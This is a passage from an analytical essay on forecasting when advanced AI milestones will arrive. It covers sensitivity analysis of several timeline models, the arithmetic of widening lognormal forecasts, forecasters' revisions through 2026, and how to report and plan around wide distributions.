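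Lifland, who doubted that uplift data would narrow the forecast much, replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or its trend. The figure of 1.6 was also out of date. With the correct figure, 1.8, Kwa's calculation reaches 95% in 2.7 years instead of 3.9. This small change to a poorly measured number moved the answer by more than a year, which supports Lifland's doubt. The two agreed that using uplift directly could plausibly be the better approach by the end of 2026.

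Another commenter objected to Kwa presenting the wide range of dates that d produces as a fault. The commenter argued that a good model should reflect high uncertainty if reality is highly uncertain, and that the wide estimate should stay in until someone has collected the uplift data. Precise models tend to make people overconfident, so it is wiser to put uncertainty into the model than to leave it in its assumptions.

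Kwa answered that his guess for uplift, 1.4 to 2.5, was no less empirical than the AI Futures Project's guesses about time horizons, and that it led to a narrower forecast. He also opposed widening a model's intervals artificially to match the forecaster's overall uncertainty. When the two differ, the cause is more likely to be factors outside the model, and the forecaster has to decide whether they are worth adding.

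Kwa is right about artificial widening. If a modeller widened the range for β to allow for a possible slowdown in chip production, the forecast would widen too, but a sensitivity analysis would attribute the added uncertainty to diminishing returns instead of computing power. Saltelli and colleagues recommend checking whether a modeller has inflated or reduced the uncertainty in the inputs.

That check also supports the commenter. Removing d narrowed the forecast without any new measurements, and moved much of the uncertainty into 1/v and the assumed shape of the automation curve. Even the range for present automation is debatable, since an uplift of 2.5 implies 60% and the model's range stops at 50%. Kwa's interval is a reasonable description of what follows from his assumptions, but it is too narrow as an estimate of when 99% automation will arrive.

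### The AI Futures Model and GATE

The AI Futures Project published a basic sensitivity analysis of its model and made the most influential parameters the five main sliders on the model's website. The project acknowledges that only some of the parameter values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The analysis is useful because it helps identify the guesses with the largest effects, which are the ones where better evidence would help most.

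Setting d to 1 gave 2049 in Kwa's test, 2035 with the values of one of Lifland's colleagues, and 2042 when another reader tried it on the website. The result of a one-at-a-time test can therefore depend heavily on the values of the other inputs.

Tom Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model had a similar supplement. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* includes 10,000 random samples of the model's parameters, along with a ranking of their importance that it calls a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

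Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models AI progress as part of the whole economy. One part of the model converts investment into effective computation, a second converts that computation into automated tasks, and a third calculates the effect on output, some of which the economy reinvests in AI. The AI Futures Project reports that, with median parameters, GATE predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034.

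The speed of automation in GATE depends mainly on the "FLOP gap", which determines how much more computation full automation needs than partial automation. The FLOP gap has much the same role as 1/v in Kwa's model, where going from 20% to 99% automation requires effective computation to grow by about 4 orders of magnitude if 1/v is 1.5 and about 11 if it is 4.2. Nobody has measured either input directly.

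Epoch AI encourages other researchers to vary GATE's parameters systematically, but this is harder to do than with Kwa's model. GATE has over forty parameters, and the program searches for the investment plan that gives the best result for the economy. The search can fail for some parameter values, so a sudden change in the output may come from a numerical error. Epoch AI's documentation suggests changing the parameters slightly to see whether an unexpected result remains.

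The same documentation describes GATE's numerical predictions as much less reliable than its qualitative conclusions. One of those conclusions, that widespread automation leads to explosive economic growth, held up across settings better than Epoch AI expected, but the timing of that growth can still be very uncertain.

Varying parameters also can't reveal the effect of what a model leaves out. GATE has no limit on training data, which could make its automation dates too early. It also combines all algorithmic progress into a single measure of effective computation. Epoch AI warns that this could make the dates for important levels of automation too early or too late.

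## Why uncertainty points to both earlier and later dates

Every model in the previous sections leaves something out. GATE doesn't limit training data, the AI 2027 model didn't include regulation, and Kwa's model doesn't include superhuman research taste. A forecaster who knows about such gaps can widen the forecast, shift it, or do both. Believing that the model could be wrong is enough to justify widening the forecast, but shifting it requires a reason to think the model is wrong in a particular direction.

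### What widening does to each end

Suppose the wait T for a milestone is lognormal with a median of 5 years. The chance that it arrives within t years is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/5) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the wait and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For t = 2, the logarithm is −0.92. Dividing by a σ of 0.5 gives −1.83, and 3% of the curve lies below that. Dividing by a σ of 1 gives −0.92, and 18% lies below that.

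| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 2 years | 3% | 18% |
| Chance of arrival within 5 years | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of arrival within 10 years | 92% | 76% |
| Chance of a wait over 15 years | 1% | 14% |
| 80% interval | 2.6 to 9.5 years | 1.4 to 18 years |

Widening a forecast distribution without moving its median raises the probability of arrival by any date before the median and lowers it for any date after. If the median is between two and ten years away, greater uncertainty is therefore a reason to assign more probability to arrival within two years and less to arrival within ten.

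This holds when the median stays put. Forecasters who think in terms of an average or a "most likely year" may hold something else fixed without noticing, and the result is very different:

| Held fixed while σ rises from 0.5 to 1 | New median | Chance within 2 years | Chance of over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (5 years) | 5.0 years | 18% | 14% |
| Mean (5.7 years) | 3.4 years | 29% | 7% |
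| Mode (3.9 years) | 10.6 years | 5% | 36% |

Becoming less sure of the date more than doubles the median wait if the most likely year stays the same, but makes the median a year and a half earlier if the average stays the same. Some of the disagreement about whether uncertainty implies earlier or later dates probably comes from which of the two people keep fixed.

### Why the later side is longer

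The time until an AI milestone is the amount of progress still needed divided by the rate of progress. If the expected wait is 5 years and progress is twice as fast as expected, the milestone arrives 2.5 years early. If progress is half as fast, it arrives 5 years late. When the rate is off by a factor of four, the milestone arrives 3.75 years early or 15 years late. It can't arrive more than 5 years early, but there is no limit to how late it can be.

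When growth in inputs slows over time, the range of possible dates extends further on the later side. According to a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, the forecasters might become less confident about the milestone's date if it starts to look further away. Computing power and research staff grow more slowly later on, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is needed covers more years.

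The length of a tail in years doesn't determine its probability. Kokotajlo's personal forecast of December 2025, published by the AI Futures Project, gave about 9% to "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and about 6% to no AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2050, so a single year had more probability than all the years after 2050. Lifland's forecast for the automated coder, made at the same time, had a 10th percentile in mid-2027, a year and a half away, and a 90th percentile in 2085. The second date is decades further away, but he gave the same 10% probability to the coder arriving before mid-2027 as to it not arriving by 2085.

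### Arguments that run in one direction

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes the "safe uncertainty fallacy" as arguing that because nobody has any idea how a situation will turn out, it will be fine. He was criticizing an argument about AI risk by the economist Tyler Cowen, but he wrote that people had used the same reasoning on AI timelines for years, arguing that because nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, it won't arrive soon. The conclusion doesn't follow, because people who don't know the date can't rule out an early one.

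A better, similar-sounding argument is that a forecaster who expected a long timeline before seeing a model, and then decides that the model deserves little trust, should move back towards the original estimate. Alexander considers the equivalent defence for AI risk, that weak arguments shouldn't shift anyone far from a low base rate.

Suppose a model with a median of 5 years and a σ of 0.5 gets half the weight, and a prior estimate with a median of 20 years and a σ of 1 gets the other half. The combined median is about 8 years, and the chance of arrival within 2 years falls from 3% under the model alone to 2%. If the prior estimate instead has a median of 5 years and the same σ of 1, the combined median stays at 5 years and the chance of arrival within 2 years rises to 11%. The model gets the same weight in both cases, so the later date in the first case comes entirely from the prior estimate,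 which has to be justified separately.

Alexander responds to the base-rate defence by arguing that choosing a base rate is as hard as any other way of thinking about the problem. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a rate of 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent successor species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests 100%.

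Timelines have the same difficulty. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the survey defined the milestone, and a combination of prediction markets that gave 2030. It also extrapolates AI companies' revenue from $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. A single organisation can also supply several starting points. A commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls that Open Philanthropy's report on semi-informative priors, which deliberately ignored most details of AI research, gave much longer timelines than biological anchors, and that its report on computing power and takeoff gave much shorter ones.

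Old estimates also need updating with later evidence. Astral Codex Ten judged in February 2026 that Cotra's original date in the 2050s was no longer plausible. Returning to that date because newer models are unreliable means relying on growth rates that turned out to be too low.

The opposite mistake is to predict an earlier date because the model leaves out something that would speed AI up. The model usually leaves out other factors too. For example, the AI Futures Model omits AI systems that improve chip design and production, which would bring later milestones forward, but it also omits shortages of training data, which would delay them.

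The trend may also already include a factor that seems to be missing, so adding it would count it twice. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project corrected an error of this kind in its own model. The model had estimated the progress behind the observed growth in time horizons as if research were moving at the speed people would manage without AI, but the growth it then applied included AI's help. Suppose AI already makes research 20% faster and the horizon doubles every 4 months with that help. Counting the help again shortens the doubling time to 3.3 months, so a milestone seven doublings away is forecast in 23 months instead of 28.

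Forecasters can also count delays twice. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, thought that AI systems' poor judgement and imperfect alignment might hold back the automation of coding. He noted that these problems had already reduced the measured benefits of AI, so a trend fitted to those measurements already included their effect. They justify a later date only if judgement and alignment improve more slowly than AI's other abilities.

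### When a one-sided correction is justified

The clearest case is a known bias, where evidence shows the direction and rough size of the error. For instance, METR's checks of its own method mostly lowered its estimates of the latest AI models' time horizons. A forecaster should correct for that bias, then widen the forecast to reflect the remaining uncertainty.

A possible delay also justifies shifting the forecast later, because it makes some runs later and none earlier. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments or companies pause AI development for two years before the milestone. If the median was 5 years and σ was 0.5, allowing for this pause raises the median to 5.7 years and lowers the chance of arrival within 2 years from 3.3% to 2.3%. Readers have to make this correction themselves for the AI Futures Project's recent dates, because since August 2026 all of its forecasters have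 assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some of the forecasters assumed there would be none.

A forecast can include one correction that can only shorten the predicted time and another that can only lengthen it. In August, Halstead adjusted the simulated time between the automated coder and TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He shortened some long takeoffs to allow for automated hardware research, by capping this time at two, five or ten years or leaving it uncapped, with equal probability. He also lengthened some short takeoffs by giving each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another.

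The third justification is a record of errors in one direction. A short record is weak evidence. If errors are equally likely to go either way, two in a row will be in the same direction half the time, and five in a row about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker still if the forecasts share data or authors.

Forecasts of AI dates have a mixed record. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec, who based his forecasts on the brain's computing power, predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. He later changed the date to 2040. Cotra and Davidson expected much slower growth than occurred. The evidence is more consistent for narrower quantities, such as near-term test scores, which Cotra repeatedly underestimated.

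An error in one quantity doesn't necessarily carry over to the forecast for a milestone. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives an example. Its author had expected time horizons on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times longer than on METR's tasks. They now seem to be about 20 times longer, so the earlier estimate was 2.3 doublings too low. On randomly selected work inside AI companies, however, horizons seem to be 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's tasks. The correction is large for a milestone made up of easily checked work, but a forecast for one that requires everything an AI company does should start from a shorter horizon than METR's.

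### Lifland's shift and Kokotajlo's wider forecast

In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from the AI Futures Model's late 2030 to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Counted from the time of the forecast, the median wait grew by a factor of about 1.3 and the wait at the 90th percentile by about 1.6, so he stretched the later end of the distribution more than the middle.

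One of Lifland's two main reasons was that training data might become scarce. The model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. He acknowledged that data could limit progress less or more than this, but guessed that modelling data would make the timeline a bit longer. That supports shifting the forecast slightly later and widening its range somewhat.

His other reason was unknown mistakes and limitations. The AI 2027 model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median had been 2030, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. This is only one forecast, and he checked it against his later views because nobody had yet built a superhuman coder. Bugs in the old model had made its dates too early, but once fixed, they were little evidence of whether any errors in the new model made its dates too early or too late.

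A more general argument for his shift is that people tend to underestimate how long projects take. Students in one experiment expected to finish their assignments ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. The argument applies best to a model that lists the steps to a milestone, since a list omits the steps nobody thought of. It is weaker for the AI Futures Model, which relies on a trend fitted to past progress, because such a trend already reflects the obstacles researchers met.

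Lifland moved some of the model's dates later and others earlier. He thought unknown mistakes would on balance slow the takeoff from the automated coder to superintelligence too, but he gave more weight to the model's omission of automated hardware research and wider economic automation, both of which would speed it up. He raised the chance that this takeoff lasts less than three years from 43% to 60%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median in January 2026 was about 1.5 years later than the model's for the automated coder and about 1.5 years earlier for TED-AI.

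Kokotajlo started from the same model and didn't know whether his own forecast should be earlier or later than its output. He had several reasons for later dates. Companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the recent rate, AI systems still learned inefficiently from data and from experience, and he wanted to err on the side of caution. His reasons for earlier dates were his intuition that full coding automation was less than five years away, the good record of his past intuitions, and private information. He kept his median where it was and widened the forecast in both directions.

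This is the better response when the reasons roughly balance, although one part of his account is odd. He expected the private information to lead him to an earlier date once he had learned more. A consistent forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities that later evidence might lead to:

P(now) = E[P(later)]

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of arrival by 2030 at 50%. They can also think there is a 70% chance that new evidence will raise that figure to 56% and a 30% chance that it will lower it to 36%, because the weighted average is still 50%. A revision towards earlier dates can therefore be more likely than one towards later dates. But if the forecaster expects the figure to rise on average, they should raise it by that average amount now.

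Halstead's adjustment in August 2026 is harder to classify. He thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. These reductions could reflect a later median or a wider distribution, because widening a forecast also lowers the probability of an automated coder by any date after the median. If the distribution was lognormal before and after, his figures imply that the change was mostly widening, with σ rising from about 1.2 to 1.5 and the median moving by only about six months, from mid-2028 to the end of that year.

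### "Conservative" assumptions in METR's simpler model

Kwa calls three assumptions in METR's simpler model conservative, including the absence of superexponential growth. Each makes rapid progress harder, but even with all three, the actual date could still be later than his date of about 2032.

Kwa identifies one choice that makes his date earlier. In his equations, more computing power can always compensate for a shortage of labour, so infinite computing power would produce infinite progress, which it would not do in the AI Futures Model. He expects the difference to matter little, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the period. He also assumes that a task never holds up the others once AI can do it, whereas automated tasks in the AI Futures Model initially run only somewhat faster than human work. This assumption probably makes his date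 earlier too. His date would also be too early if computing power grew more slowly than he assumes.

Conservative assumptions work well in an "even if" argument. Kwa's main conclusion is that existing trends would still produce extremely powerful AI on a medium timescale even if full coding automation and superhuman research taste never arrive. Leaving those out makes this conclusion stronger. In a central forecast, however, a forecaster who thinks superexponential growth has a 40% chance should include it in 40% of runs, because leaving it out biases the median towards later dates and removes many of the earliest dates.

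### How forecasters have revised their dates

The AI Futures Project has published a history of its forecasters' medians for AGI, by which it now means TED-AI. Some of the older entries come from statements about slightly different milestones. The last row subtracts the shift of about 1.5 years reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026):

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
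|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Both medians moved later during 2025 and earlier in the spring of 2026, so anyone who expected the next revision to go the same way as those in 2025 would have been wrong. Lifland had also moved his median earlier by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, then later by four years.

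A median date can move later simply because time passes and the milestone hasn't arrived, even without other evidence of slower progress. If a milestone has a median wait of 5 years and a σ of 1, and it hasn't arrived after 2 years, the runs that reached it by then drop out and the median date moves back by 15 months. With a σ of 0.5, it moves back by about one month. This effect would account for only three or four months of Kokotajlo's change between April 2025 and January 2026. In November 2025 he said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In December he said he had moved to later dates because he was mostly following the new AI Futures Model instead of his intuitions. The AI Futures Project reported that improvements to its modelling had changed its forecasters' views more than new evidence had.

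In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, after METR published its new task set and results for newer AI models. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. A new model can therefore affect a forecast twice, by raising the measured horizon and by lowering the horizon thought to be required.

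Press coverage made the 2025 revisions look larger than they were. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median or with the model's output at median settings. In a right-skewed forecast, the median is later than the most likely year, so part of the apparent delay would have appeared even if the forecast had not changed.

Other forecasts moved at different times. Between 2025 and July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their forecast for "weakly general AI", a milestone defined by a fixed set of tests, to a later date, August 2028. In 2020, Lifland had forecast 2041 for the same milestone. Passing those tests is much easier than matching the best experts at almost everything, so the Metaculus date isn't directly comparable with the medians in the table.

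New data shifted the forecast from Davidson's takeoff model the most. The AI Futures Project reports that the model originally predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's settings, and that it predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated figures for computing power and algorithms. Widening the original forecast would have given those earlier dates more probability, but measurements of growth were needed to show that its central date was wrong.

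### The revisions of November 2026

The largest recent revision followed METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the acceleration.

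In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even the group's most aggressive settings, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Kokotajlo had become slightly more confident that month because three methods of forecasting the automated coder agreed. But all three relied on the same model of how AI speeds up research, so their agreement did little to rule out an error in that model.

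The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Such a system could do all AI research and development without people, so it would be well beyond the automated coder. Kokotajlo had earlier forecast a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Extending recent trends gave dates from the second half of 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the trend. When the forecasters kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

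Filtering the runs this way treats 1.7 as an exact measurement. Suppose a forecaster had expected a speed-up of 1.25, with a 4% chance of more than 1.7. Suppose also that the new estimate of 1.7 has a 95% interval that extends by a factor of 1.5 either way, about as wide as METR's range. If both distributions are lognormal, combining them gives a best estimate of about 1.4. Such a surprising result also suggests that the earlier forecast was too narrow, which would bring the combined estimate closer to 1.7. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

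METR's reservations could support either earlier or later dates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. It adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check how these possibilities balance.

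The blogger thezvi argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that much of the evidence had been available earlier. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its document for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks before, and had reported about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If forecasters had accepted Anthropic's figures, METR's report would have changed their forecasts much less, but they had reason to wait for an outside check on a company's claims about itself.

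In the later post *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warned that some people were overreacting. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Lifland and colleagues are much less sure about TED-AI, the harder milestone. Their estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so the chance that it doesn't also ranges from 35% to 65%.

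## Reporting and using a wide forecast

The public often hears only a single year from a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone. A year is easy to remember, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster is uncertain by months or by decades.

### What a single year leaves out

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines a probability distribution for when TED-AI will arrive, which Kokotajlo published before his November 2026 revision. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

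Ord divides the probability by US presidential terms:

| Period | Chance that TED-AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Someone who planned only for the likeliest term would ignore 65% of the probability.

Kokotajlo's earlier distribution implied a 10% to 27% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues raised this to between 35% and 65%. The new forecast would have completely surprised someone who remembered only "2030", even though the full earlier distribution had already made 2027 a serious possibility.

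Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" describes the earlier distribution better than "four years", which most people would take to mean between three and five years. He admits that the phrase understates the information in the distribution. By Kokotajlo's figures, arrival by January 2033 was 1.7 times as likely as later arrival, which is useful to a planner.

Reporting a few percentiles preserves more of this information. One reader of Ord's essay proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th, as American universities do for the test scores of admitted students. Another doubted that most people would follow three numbers. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. A similar sentence for Kokotajlo's distribution would give about a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by some point in 2030, and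 at least a 10% chance of arrival after 2050.

### Disagreement between experts

Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He means AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's.

He argues for a distribution this wide because well-informed people disagree so much. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI comparable to a country full of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone confident in a narrow range of years must believe that most people with other views are wrong, even though those people are equally well informed and some bring evidence from other fields.

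Many experts also have wide distributions. Ord cites a 2023 Epoch AI summary of leading estimates, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

Combining experts' forecasts widens the interval further. Suppose one expert's median wait is 4 years and another's is 20, and both distributions are lognormal with a σ of 0.8. The upper end of each expert's 80% interval is about eight times the lower end. A forecaster who gives the two experts equal weight gets a median of 9 years and an 80% interval from 2 to 39 years, so the upper end is almost 20 times the lower.

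Giving experts equal weight is a judgement, and a forecaster who has studied the arguments closely may have good reasons to trust one expert more. Amodei and Erdil also disagree partly because they were forecasting different milestones. One reader made a similar objection to Ord's examples of transformative effects, which include some that could happen years apart, such as making half of all people permanently unemployable and doubling the pace of technological progress.

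Ord replied that a precise milestone has drawbacks too. If forecasters predict when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, they end up arguing about the hardest 1% of those jobs. Planners would still have to guess how that date relates to the one they care about, such as the deadline for making AI safe. A loose definition can therefore be better for planning, but it widens the forecast and makes it hard to score.

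### How the public read *AI 2027*

When the *AI 2027* scenario came out, its authors' median forecasts were already later than 2027. Scott Alexander, who worked on it, acknowledged this in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, or about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

Many news outlets still presented 2027 as a firm prediction. When the AI Futures Project published later dates, the headline of the Croatian news report *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, from tportal, said Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027 and then moved the deadline. Antena 3's Romanian report, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, announced that the end was coming later. Both articles relayed a story from The Guardian, and both explained further down that 2027 had been only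 the most likely date. Less than a year later, the project's forecasters were again predicting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Ord worries that if 2027 passes uneventfully, people will dismiss everyone associated with the scenario. One of the scenario's authors defended choosing the most likely year, arguing that any date between about the 15th and 85th percentiles is acceptable if the forecasters are open about it. They were open about it, but most people saw only the title, which gave a year and no probability.

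The AI Futures Project has since changed the default settings of its online model from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. According to Longterm Wiki, it did this to reduce public confusion.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, assuming it does, gives a median of 2050. The forecaster's overall probability of AGI by 2050 is then only 40%, which is half of 80%.

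The unconditional median is the date t at which

0.8 × F(t) = 0.5

where F(t) is the chance of arrival by t, given arrival before 2100. F(t) must therefore be 62.5%, so the unconditional median is at about the 62nd percentile of the conditional distribution. If the wait from 2026 is roughly lognormal with a σ of 0.5, that is around 2054.

The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI development, which it considers more informative than trying to allow for every possible slowdown. This is sensible for a government deciding whether to intervene, because it needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. A forecast that already includes a guess about the government's decision doesn't provide that.

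For most other purposes, readers need to add the slowdown back in. If A is arrival by a given date and C is the condition, then

P(A) = P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)

Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one. If a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 45%, so the milestone is no longer more likely than not.

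A slowdown is a real possibility. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Amodei called for the industry to slow down while METR was still assessing his company. Lifland and colleagues also want an industry-wide pause. If they got one and 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, their forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have been met. Forecasters should therefore define in advance how much of a slowdown would break the condition. Otherwise they could use a small delay to excuse a wrong forecast.

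Conditional forecasts can also show where people disagree. METR (2025) describes a study with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate, both unconditionally and assuming AI had reached certain abilities. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical. They therefore disagreed partly about what such an AI system would lead to, and better evidence about when it will arrive would not settle that disagreement.

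### Probability and stakes

Ord thinks some disputes about timelines come from people talking about different parts of the same distribution. Those who warn of an early date often mean that it is possible and would matter enormously, which is compatible with others' point that a wait of 10 to 20 years is more likely than one of a few years.

The value of preparing for a date depends on how likely that date is and how much difference the preparation would make. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. An hour of preparation for early arrival does 6 units of good if AI arrives early, and an hour of preparation for late arrival does 1 unit if AI arrives late. The expected values are 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival, so preparing for early arrival is the better use of the hour even though late arrival is four times as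 likely.

If p is the chance of early arrival, the two uses are equally good when work on early arrival is (1 − p)/p times as effective as the other. That ratio is 4 if p is 20%, and 1 if p is 50%.

Forecasters should not adjust a probability to reflect the stakes. If a forecaster raised the 20% to 40% because early arrival would be more dangerous, a planner who then multiplied it by six to account for that danger would count the danger twice. Work on early arrival would appear four times as valuable as work on late arrival, instead of 1.5 times.

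Ord also warns officials against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it probably won't clear until the events are happening and only crude responses are left.

### Dividing effort between early and late dates

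In his essay for Forethought, Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk are preparing heavily for it, perhaps too heavily, though he isn't sure because nobody can easily see all of their work. He wants some of them to choose projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or writing a book.

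Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving before then. That chance reduces the book's expected value by 20%, so the book is worth writing if its value would otherwise be at least 1.25 times that of what the author could achieve immediately. Under the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord discusses, a five-year project started in 2026 would be more likely than not to finish too late, so it would have to be more than twice as valuable as the immediate alternative.

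Late arrival also changes which plans make sense. By 2035 the United States could have had two more presidents, different companies could lead the AI industry, and China could have spent 13 years building up its own chip industry in response to export controls. Plans that rely on today's politicians or companies would lose much of their value.

One reply to the essay agrees with many of these points but argues that most people should still focus on early arrival. Few people work on AI risk now, so each can achieve more. It's also easier to plan for a world that has changed little, and early arrival is probably more dangerous. The reply adds that work on early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, but work on late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

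The reply gives roughly a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. At that probability, work on early arrival needs to be only slightly more effective to be the better choice, but at Ord's 20% it needs to be more than four times as effective. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the forecasts. Full automation of AI research could come before transformative AI as Ord defines it, which would explain part of the difference between the forecasts.

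The best choice for one person also depends on what others are doing. If nearly all the effort goes into preparing for early arrival, a neglected project that prepares for late arrival may do more good than another project for early arrival, even under the reply's probabilities.

In November 2026 thezvi argued that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

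### Acting on a weak model

titotal's objection to basing life decisions on the AI 2027 model came from his own field. In physics, he wrote, people generally want a model to have strong theoretical support or a good match with data before they make decisions based on it, and he thought this one had neither. He recommended plans "robust to extreme uncertainty" and warned against actions that would turn out badly if the forecast were wrong.

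The AI Futures Project agreed with that advice but replied that every plan assumes some timeline. Lifland's example is law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. A student can estimate the chance that AGI arrives before graduation and decide whether the degree is still worth it. A student who refuses to consider AGI because it's too speculative is in effect assuming it's far away, and one who avoids all costly commitments is in effect assuming it may be close.

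Lifland added that "extreme uncertainty" can describe very different forecasts. Spreading the probability evenly over the next 1,000 years gives a 1% chance of AGI in the next decade. Giving some weight to the views of people at AI companies makes the chance much higher.

One formal way to make a robust choice is to consider every plausible distribution and choose the plan whose worst expected result is best. Suppose the chance of early arrival could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and three plans have these made-up values:

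| Plan | Value if AI is early | Value if AI is late | Expected value at 20% | Expected value at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on early arrival | 10 | 2 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Bet on late arrival | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Hedge | 6 | 7 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

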